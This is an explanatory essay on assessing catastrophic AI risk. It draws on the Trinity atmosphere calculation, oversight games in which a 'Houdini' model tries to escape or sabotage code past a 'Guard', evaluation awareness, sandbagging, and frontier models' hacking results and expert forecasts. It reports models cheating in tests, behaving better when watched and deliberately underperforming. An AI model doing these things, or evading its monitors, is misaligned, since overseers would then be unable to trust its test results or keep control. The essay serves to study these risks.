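Two further facts strengthened the conclusion. To sustain the reaction, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature. That would take over a thousand tonnes of nuclear fuel even at perfect efficiency, whereas the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball that large, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off even more energy.

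The physicists acknowledged that the air might still burn in some more complex way, and they wanted better experiments. In 1979, a more complete analysis by Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. To ignite, the oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a 20-million-megaton bomb.

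A good theory can still give a wrong answer. In 1954 the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll released about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times the predicted yield. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. But their theory helped them find the mistake, because it identified the quantities that determined the yield.

People often associate the atmosphere calculation with a probability that it did not produce. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes a 1959 interview with the writer Pearl Buck in which Compton reportedly put the odds of disaster at "slightly less" than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says Buck's article gave a limit of three in a million, which is nine times as high. LA-602 contains a ratio of energies but does not convert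 it into odds. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Scientific American that it had never occurred to him that the test would ignite the atmosphere.

### A similar figure for AI

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a paper by Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT, propose a "Compton constant" for AI. It is the probability that superintelligent AI escapes human control. They point out that the United States already has numerical safety standards for other dangerous technologies, such as a limit of one case of core damage in 10,000 years of running a nuclear reactor. (They give Compton's own figure as three in 100,000, about ninety times the odds in Scientific American, and call the story apocryphal.)

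Their method treats oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a stronger Houdini, which tries to escape it. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where H and G are the two ratings in that game. If they are equal, the Guard wins half the time, and if Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one time in eleven.

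The researchers then measured how ratings in four games changed as language models' general capability increased. In one, Houdini hid a harmful feature in a computer program, and in another it role-played an escape from an AI company. The other two were Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a secret killer, and a debate before a judge. More capable models judged debates better but were no better at misleading a judge. In the programming game, greater capability helped Houdini more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models produced more sabotaged programs that worked. The sabotage in those working programs was no harder to spot.

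Engels and colleagues used these results to estimate how well a chain of supervisors would work, in which people trust one model to supervise a slightly stronger one, then trust that model to supervise the next. The chain fails if any link fails, so a chain of three links that each hold 80% of the time holds only 51% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the best chains would keep control 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the programming game and 9.4% in the role-played escape. Even the debate result is barely better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

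The danger also grows with each new generation of AI. If each generation has a probability p of permanently escaping human control, the probability that people still have control after n generations is (1 − p)^n. With p at 10%, this falls below half after seven generations, which would take three and a half years if a new one appeared every six months.

This work makes oversight measurable, but it is much further from an answer than LA-602 was. The physicists could set every unknown quantity to a dangerous extreme because known physics limited how dangerous it could be. Nobody knows of a similar limit on how well an AI system could deceive its supervisors. The models in the games also played Houdini because researchers told them to, and the estimates extrapolate linearly from today's models to much stronger ones. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified and want more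 realistic tests before anyone uses the method to estimate the constant.

Tegmark puts the danger from highly advanced AI at 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He wants the companies that build such systems to calculate the constant and agree on a method. Their numbers might differ widely, but the companies would have to state their assumptions, as the physicists did, and outsiders could then look for the weakest one.

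### Technologies people used before they understood them

People have often managed dangerous technologies without a theory of how they worked. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712. Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of how heat produces motion until 1824, and physicists took another 25 years or so to establish the laws of thermodynamics. Meanwhile, boilers exploded in factories and on trains and ships. In 1865 an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people on the Mississippi. Engineers learned from such accidents which metals, joints and pressures were safe. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state introduced detailed rules for building boilers, and a national code followed.

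Like AI, anaesthesia works through mechanisms that are still not fully understood. The dentist William Morton publicly demonstrated ether in Boston in 1846. Fifteen months later Hannah Greener, a healthy fifteen-year-old, died under chloroform while having a toenail removed. Doctors made anaesthesia much safer by recording deaths, adjusting doses, training specialists and monitoring patients' breathing and oxygen. They could do this without a full theory because human bodies respond in broadly similar ways, so what they learned from one patient's death applied to later patients.

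Other systems are dangerous because they are too complicated for anyone to follow, even though people understand every part. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where both the parts interact in ways nobody expects and one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought there was too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

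Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make such systems worse by adding parts that interact. Automated finance has both of the features he described. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally activated old code on one of its servers and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. AI agents that exchange messages and act within seconds would also fit his description, even if they were not superintelligent.

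Aviation shows that even complicated systems can become very safe. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators recovered wreckage from the sea and repeatedly pressurized another Comet in a water tank until its cabin burst. They found that the metal had weakened with use, and manufacturers changed how they designed and tested aircraft.

Everyday experience with software offers a similar reason for confidence. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an early version of the argument by Alfonseca and colleagues, acknowledges that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Nobody can prove that opening an app will not start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, but people use their phones every day without disaster. The paper doubts that this confidence would carry over to superintelligent machines, because it is harder to predict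 what systems that learn will eventually do.

These precedents show that people have relied on things they did not understand. They learned from accidents instead. A boiler explosion killed the people nearby, but everyone else could investigate it and build the next boiler differently. The next boiler was also similar enough to the last one for the lesson to apply.

### When the first failure is final

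Trial and error does not work if the first failure leaves nobody able to correct it. Before testing a bomb, Manhattan Project physicists therefore wanted to calculate whether it would set the atmosphere on fire. A global nuclear war could also be a failure of this kind, so irreversible danger is not unique to AI.

A long period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a technology is safe. Rendall and colleagues write that, because there has been no nuclear war so far, states have come to behave as if deterrence will work forever. But even if the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the probability of going eighty years without one would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%.

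Developers still learn about AI by trial and error. The Hugging Face break-in led to outside investigations and better monitoring, much as an air crash would. Trial and error works as long as each failure is small enough to reverse and developers learn something from it that applies to the next system. It would stop working if an AI system could prevent people from shutting it down or replacing it.

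Collective human ability matters most here, because an AI system's escape is permanent only if the system gets past everyone who could stop it. But a less capable AI could also cause an irreversible disaster, for example by helping someone release a dangerous pathogen. Trial and error would then fail because of the pathogen.

### Pathogens

Pathogens are the hardest counterexample to the claim that AI is a new kind of danger. They copy themselves, spread whether or not people want them to, and adapt to attempts to stop them. People have released them on purpose without being able to predict the outcome. In 1950 Australian scientists introduced the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common, because rabbits infected with them lived longer and passed the virus to more rabbits. The rabbits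 also evolved resistance. The scientists had not designed either change, and they could not recall the virus.

AI is not the first technology that can multiply, adapt to safeguards or escape control permanently. Pathogens are in one way harder to stop, because they need only a host, while AI needs computers and electricity that people can cut off.

Unlike earlier dangerous technologies, AI has foresight. A virus, by contrast, develops drug resistance through chance mutations. Suppose one virus in a million has a mutation that defeats a certain drug, and one in a million has a separate, independent mutation that defeats a second drug. Among a billion viruses, about a thousand will survive the first drug. But only one virus in a trillion has both mutations, so there is just a 0.1% chance that any of the billion survives the two drugs together. This is why doctors treat HIV with several drugs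 at once.

An AI agent can look for a single way around two safeguards, as a burglar who bribes the security guard gets past both the lock and the alarm. Several layers of protection still help, but engineers cannot calculate how much by simply multiplying their failure rates, because the failures may not be independent. An agent could also read about a safeguard and prepare for it in advance, whereas a virus population adapts only as some of its members survive and others do not. Unlike a virus, an agent could behave better in a test because it recognizes that it is being watched.

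How much these differences matter depends on how well an agent plans compared with its opponents. An agent that planned badly might be easier to stop than influenza, but one that planned better than the people and machines defending against it would be harder to stop than any pathogen, because it could also earn money, persuade people and write software.

Laboratories study dangerous viruses in sealed rooms, under rules that become stricter as the danger increases. These precautions can fail. In 1978, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died after catching smallpox in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory. But the comparison still suggests that most of the safety work on advanced AI has to come before release, because a released system may be impossible to recall.

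### What is new in an AI race

Rendall and colleagues compare a possible race to superintelligence between the United States and China with earlier arms races. They find three dangers, two of which are familiar. A country might lose the race, or the race might start a war.

Countries can count each other's missile silos by satellite, but they can't measure AI capabilities that way, so each might overestimate its chances in a war. To save time, governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union built its partly automatic "dead hand" system for nuclear retaliation. A country that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage from AI might attack first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over its AI programme, but they think the danger would grow if one side saw the other's AI improving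 itself very rapidly.

The third danger, which they call new, is that humanity could lose control of its future to agents far more intelligent than people. The winner of an AI race could lose everything too, unlike the winner of an ordinary arms race, whose weapon does not turn against it. Competition makes this more likely because each side has less time for safety research and more reason to keep its work secret.

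The fear in the 1940s that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere is a partial precedent for the risk from advanced AI. Such a fire would have destroyed the first country to test a bomb along with everyone else, and the physicist Arthur Compton told the writer Pearl Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance. The danger from AI would arise differently, because an AI system could have goals and work around attempts to stop it, which a fire cannot do. Physicists could also rule out the fire by calculation, whereas AI developers have no theory that would let them rule out a loss of control.

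This difference depends more than the others on AI exceeding collective human ability. Rendall and colleagues consider a system that may be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice, and they compare humans controlling it to small children controlling an adult. The comparison fits only if the gap is that wide and the system has some way to act. A less capable system could still make the two familiar dangers worse.

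Rendall and colleagues do not think an AI race is inevitable. In their view, American companies and officials have largely created the story of a race with China, and China does not yet appear to be racing. The shared danger also gives rivals a reason to cooperate, because no country gains if another loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues think countries could share AI safety methods for the same reason.

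## Why do unknown capabilities make the risk hard to assess?

Countries that shared AI safety methods would still have to decide which dangers to guard against. The usual four steps are to list the hazards, estimate their likelihood, estimate their severity and choose safeguards. Unknown capabilities make all four steps harder. These are abilities that a system has, or would have after small changes, but that its developers have not measured.

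### Four steps at a water company

To find out how a water company's pumping station might fail, many engineers would use failure mode and effects analysis. They score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it would be, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. If a sticking valve gets 8 × 3 × 4 = 96 and a flat alarm battery gets 6 × 5 × 2 = 60, they fix the valve first.

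If an AI agent runs the station, with access to the pump settings and the company's email, the engineers will list "agent sets the pressure too high" because they know it can do that. They will not list "agent finds an unknown flaw in the billing software and takes over the company's accounts" unless they suspect the agent can find such flaws. A hazard missing from the list gets no score and no safeguard, so the assessment understates the total risk. If the listed hazards have an expected loss of $200,000 a year, and the missing one has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of costing $1 billion, the true expected loss is $1.2 million a year.

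Likelihood is hard to estimate even for hazards on the list. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from records of thousands of similar valves, but there are no such records for an ability that nobody has measured. Sienicki and Sienicki call their study of AI catastrophe a failure-mode analysis, yet they decline to score how often each failure would occur or how easily people could detect it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers, such as that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The report lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. Experts' numerical estimates of the chance of catastrophe also differ widely.

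How much harm an agent does depends on what it could do next. An agent that breaks into one computer does little harm if it can get no further, but a great deal if it can take over the whole network. Engineers who don't know how well it can hack can't tell which situation they are in.

Safeguards also depend on measured ability, because AI companies often set them by capability level. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" for hacking if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at "High", the level below. If tests understate what a model can do, the company may give a Critical model the safeguards meant for a High one.

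### Why tests give a lower bound

A model that passes a fair test can do the task, at least under the test's conditions. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out. A test therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do. Elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out a model's abilities, can raise that bound without anyone building a new model.

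*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) shows how a test can miss what a model is able to do. A version of GPT-3 solved 17.7% of a set of arithmetic word problems when given only the questions, and 78.7% when the words "Let's think step by step" were added. On a harder set, the same words raised the score from 10.4% to 40.7%. The model's weights did not change, so someone who had tested it only with plain questions would have thought it was poor at such problems, when it could solve about four times as many.

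Test scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets, and a real attacker can usually try more than once. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists some hacking tests that score single attempts and others that count a success in any of 16. A model that succeeds one time in five would score 20% on single attempts but have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁶) of passing with 16.

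People can also improve a model after its developers have finished testing it. Tom Davidson and colleagues studied such improvements, including better prompts and the use of tools, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most of the improvements raised performance on the relevant tests as much as training the model with more than five times the computing power would have. Developers who release a model's weights therefore have to judge what other people could add to it.

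Testers can narrow the gap by training the model to do its best. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), using models built to imitate a weaker system unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the full ability without the password. This suggests that a model cannot easily hide an ability from testers who train it. But the researchers knew which ability they were looking for, and people cannot write demonstrations of a task that they have not thought of or cannot do themselves.

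### The dispute over emergent abilities

Unknown capabilities would matter less if developers could predict what the next model will be able to do, but in 2022 many researchers thought developers could not. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples is arithmetic with small numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose abruptly at about that size.

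Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied a year later in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers kept score. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer, and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p⁵:

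| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

Accuracy on each digit of an arithmetic answer could rise steadily from one model to the next while the share of fully correct answers stayed near zero and then shot up. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly when answers got partial credit. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two strict scoring rules.

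Their argument made prediction look more feasible, since a developer who tracks the smooth quantity can see a jump coming, but the jumps can still do harm. An attack on a computer network may have 32 steps, all of which have to work. If each step has a 90% chance of working and can't be retried, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds about half the time. The company under attack cares about complete attacks, so the strict scoring rule is the right one for measuring the danger to it. Prediction also requires someone to choose the smooth quantity and measure it in advance, which nobody will do for an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

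By 2025, researchers could predict average progress better than individual abilities. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measured the length of software tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them. It found that the length of task leading models could complete 50% of the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A developer can use that trend to roughly estimate how long a task the next model could complete, but not to predict which tasks it could complete. In its 2026 report, Anthropic still lists the possibility that relevant capabilities will "change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its assessment.

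Even a finished model's capabilities can be hard to assess. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, using ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It concluded that the model probably could not fully automate AI research. But METR said it was uncertain, even though specialists had spent years learning to measure this ability.

### What 300 clean trials establish

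Some dangerous behaviour is rare, so a developer may test for it many times and never see it. Suppose testers run 300 trials and the model never misbehaves. If it misbehaves with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this record, statisticians set that chance at 5% and solve for p:

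(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. When there are no failures in n trials and n is large, the limit is close to 3/n.

If people use a model 10 million times, a 1% failure rate means 100,000 failures, and 300 clean trials do not rule out a rate that high. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no more than one in a million, or about ten failures, testers would need about 3 million clean trials. Aircraft manufacturers have a similar problem with rare faults, but they can calculate how often a whole system fails from the known failure rates of its parts. Nobody has such figures for the parts of a neural network.

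The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A model tested on 300 polite requests in English may behave differently with an angry user, in another language or after eight hours of work on one task. More trials of the same sort would lower the calculated limit, but it still wouldn't apply to those situations.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model can recognise a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars could, it may behave differently in the test than in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a system's ability to recognise that people are testing it. The model may mention the test in its written reasoning, or its awareness may show only in its internal activity.

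The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties people rely on to monitor AI are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

That could greatly reduce what testers can conclude from the same 300 trials without a failure. In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it considers that it may be in a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of the trials, only the other 12 provide evidence of how it behaves when it has no such suspicion. With no failures in those 12, testers could only limit the failure rate to about 22%, which would allow 2.2 million failures in 10 million uses.

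The real effect may be much smaller, because a model can suspect that it is being tested and still act as it would have otherwise. It may also have the same suspicion during real work, in which case the tests do resemble real use. Testers need to know how much the suspicion changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt said that the situation was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and the researcher calls it very tentative. It tested only one situation, so the 34% is not an estimate of how often the model cheats in general.

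OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and the effect depended on whether the description was correct.

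These findings may be compatible. The line in the Fable experiment mentioned agent behaviour, which also hinted at what the researcher was measuring. If so, the main problem is that models guess what testers want, and a wrong guess can make a model look worse than it is. Test results could then be wrong in either direction, and adding a safety margin would not be enough to correct them.

To measure how often recognizing a test affects a model's decisions, Anthropic had an AI investigator read the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during the company's automated audits. The investigator linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that the company barely estimates whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without those estimates, a reader cannot tell how far to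 adjust the audit's results.

A model that recognizes it is being tested could also hide what it can do. If it expected a high score to bring restrictions, it might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would still be a valid lower bound on its capabilities, but a misleadingly low one. Training the model to do its best, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, is one of the few available checks.

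Developers can avoid part of the problem by monitoring models in real use, where conditions are realistic by definition. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI says each of these methods has shortcomings. When developers monitor real use, they discover a failure only after it has happened, which is acceptable for a rude reply but too late for an irreversible disaster.

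### A year of surprises in hacking

Hacking is one of the abilities testers have watched most closely. AISI has tracked it since 2023, building harder tests as models improved. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

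*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. But the later version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index to see whether Mythos Preview was unusual. Scores on the index had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI gives two reasons why some observers had thought the two models were equal. Some comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, and several tests were so easy for both models that neither could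 score much higher.

The model's advantage over older models is less clear in finding flaws than in exploiting them. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search. The start-up AISLE said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, part of the surprise came from an ability that older models already had but few people had looked for. However, the comparison may overstate the small models' ability, because recognising a flaw that someone has pointed towards is easier than finding it in a large program.

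In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi disputes that the model broke the trend. He argues that it was roughly what one should have expected from a larger model after that much time, and that the real change was that companies could build larger models again. He still thinks its hacking ability crossed a frightening threshold. His explanation makes the jump less mysterious, but it would have helped forecasters only if they had known how large the model would be.

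The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against the older GPT-5.6 Sol and found modest differences on many individual tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with the old model's 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. The two models scored about the same on evading detection, at 52% and 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

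AISI then tried both models on a much harder network called Zero Energy. The institute had spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a deliberate weakness for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), this one had no intentional route in at all. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

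| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The formula for clean trials also works for successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve trials, so we can be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 78% of the time under these conditions. The conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a set-up mistake gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. The scores therefore do not show how often an attack on a real company with alert staff would succeed.

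The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April. Irregular used different targets, so its result was not wrong, but anyone who took it as the limit of GPT-6 Astra's ability would have been badly misled. Irregular's easier tasks also could not have shown the size of the gap between the models, because when one model scores 94%, another can do only slightly better. On Zero Energy, the same two models scored 0% and 100%.

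These surprises were mostly about timing. Specialists had listed AI hacking as a hazard for years, so the episode is good evidence that people misjudge when an ability will arrive, and weaker evidence that they fail to think of it. Timing still matters a lot to defenders. A bank that had planned to replace its old software just before the trend line reached Mythos Preview's level would have been about seven months late.

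### Predicting the win but not the moves

A more general reason to expect lists of hazards to be incomplete is that people have trouble imagining what a smarter mind would do. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge discussed the difficulty science-fiction writers had in imagining a future with minds greater than their own. A writer who describes a character as brilliant still has to think of the character's brilliant plan.

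Yudkowsky made the same point with chess in his essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A weak player watching Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster can be confident that Kasparov will win, but has little idea how. A player with a lead of 800 rating points would be expected to score about 99%. If the spectator can guess half of the stronger player's moves, the chance of guessing 40 in a row is about one in a trillion.

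A spectator who could predict every one of Kasparov's moves could also play them, and would then be as good as Kasparov. A weaker player must therefore fail to predict some of a stronger player's moves. Many of Kasparov's moves are obvious, but a single unexpected one can decide the game.

A list of hazards is partly a list of actions a system might take that would cause harm. If the system is much better than the people writing the list at finding ways to reach its goals, they will probably miss some of those ways. A longer list would help, but they could not tell when it was complete.

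The argument applies only to a system that is stronger than its opponents at the whole contest. In a struggle for control of the world, the system would have to be stronger than humanity with all its tools. No existing system is close to that, although a system can be stronger than the team that wrote its list of hazards. The argument also depends on knowing the system's goal, as the spectator knows that Kasparov is trying to win. People who do not know an AI system's goal cannot predict its moves or the outcome, and a system that is not working against anyone may have no hostile moves to predict.

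People can partly measure how incomplete a list is. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a biologist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 40 of them belong to species caught only once, the biologist can estimate that the next butterfly has about a 4% chance of belonging to a species not yet caught. A company could use the same calculation to estimate the chance that the next incident involving its AI agents will be of a new kind. But the estimate would hold only for similar agents in similar conditions, and a new model might change both the kinds of incident and their frequency. The method also doesn't estimate how bad a new kind of incident would be.

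### Limits that hold against any strategy

People who cannot predict a system's strategy may still be able to limit what any strategy could achieve. At the water company, a mechanical relief valve opens at 10 bar and stops the pressure from rising much further. It works whatever settings the agent chooses, because it responds to the water and has no connection to the software. Similarly, if the site stores 50 kilograms of chlorine, no plan can release more than that from the site. The engineers can therefore work out the worst case without listing the ways the agent might cause it.

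Restricting access works similarly. An agent with a prepaid card can spend only what is on the card. A system that can only answer ten yes-or-no questions can send at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different messages, so it cannot send out a copy of itself, which would take billions of bits. This is the strongest reply to the chess argument, and it supports relying on limits outside the machine.

The reply is weaker for limits that depend on software or on people, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Zero Energy followed many of the best practices for defending a network, and its designers knew of no way in. The agent could also convince a worker to remove the relief valve, or a worker could order more chlorine than usual after an email that seemed to come from a manager.

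A limit on what a system can do also does not always limit the consequences. A one-bit answer of "yes" could harm thousands of people if it wrongly confirms that a new drug is safe. A limit for one site also does not apply to a whole deployment. If copies of the same agent run 10,000 pumping stations, they have access to 500 tonnes of chlorine in total, and an assessor who studied one station would have to ask whether all of them could fail on the same day.

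## How can the risk be judged when its probability is disputed?

Governments and companies have to decide what to allow before anyone can list everything an advanced AI system might do. They can ask informed people how likely a catastrophe is. Several groups have done this since 2022, and the typical answers range from well under 1% to about 50%.

### What experts estimate

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. According to an overview by Rose Hadshar and the institute, 89 of them were experts and 80 were superforecasters. Participants tried to change one another's minds and could earn bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what the others would say.

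In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They gave different researchers different versions of the same question to see how much the wording mattered.

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the panel's ninth wave, which was conducted in May and June 2026 and covered catastrophes. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth, which covered benefits such as longer lives.

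| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | By 2100, AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2% |
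| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | By 2100, AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 10% |

The figures from 2022 and 2023 are out of date, because the people who gave them had not seen AI break into a company's servers or prove the Riemann hypothesis.

In the 2026 figures, the estimated risk depends heavily on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The risk by 2100 is 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress. If an official considers only these two scenarios and gives the rapid one a 25% chance, the overall risk is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. A colleague who agrees about everything else but gives rapid progress a 75% chance would arrive at 8%.

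The estimates vary widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts in the tournament put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' median estimate was 5% but their mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

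Estimates of "catastrophe" are hard to compare because people define it differently. Permanent disempowerment could leave everyone alive, so it would count in the 2023 survey but not in the other two. A study described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) counted any loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, which a severe cyberattack might cause without threatening humanity. In a separate question, the median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance by 2050 to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

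The researchers' estimates varied with the wording of the question. Those asked about AI causing human extinction or disempowerment gave a median probability of 5%, while those asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI gave 10%. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. The 2022 version of the survey produced the same two medians, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning loss of control may have reminded people of a way things could go wrong.

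A related study of college graduates found a far larger effect. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question gave the odds of some very unlikely events as examples. Experts probably hold firmer views, so the effect on them should be smaller, but even a tenfold shift would change how alarming their median looks.

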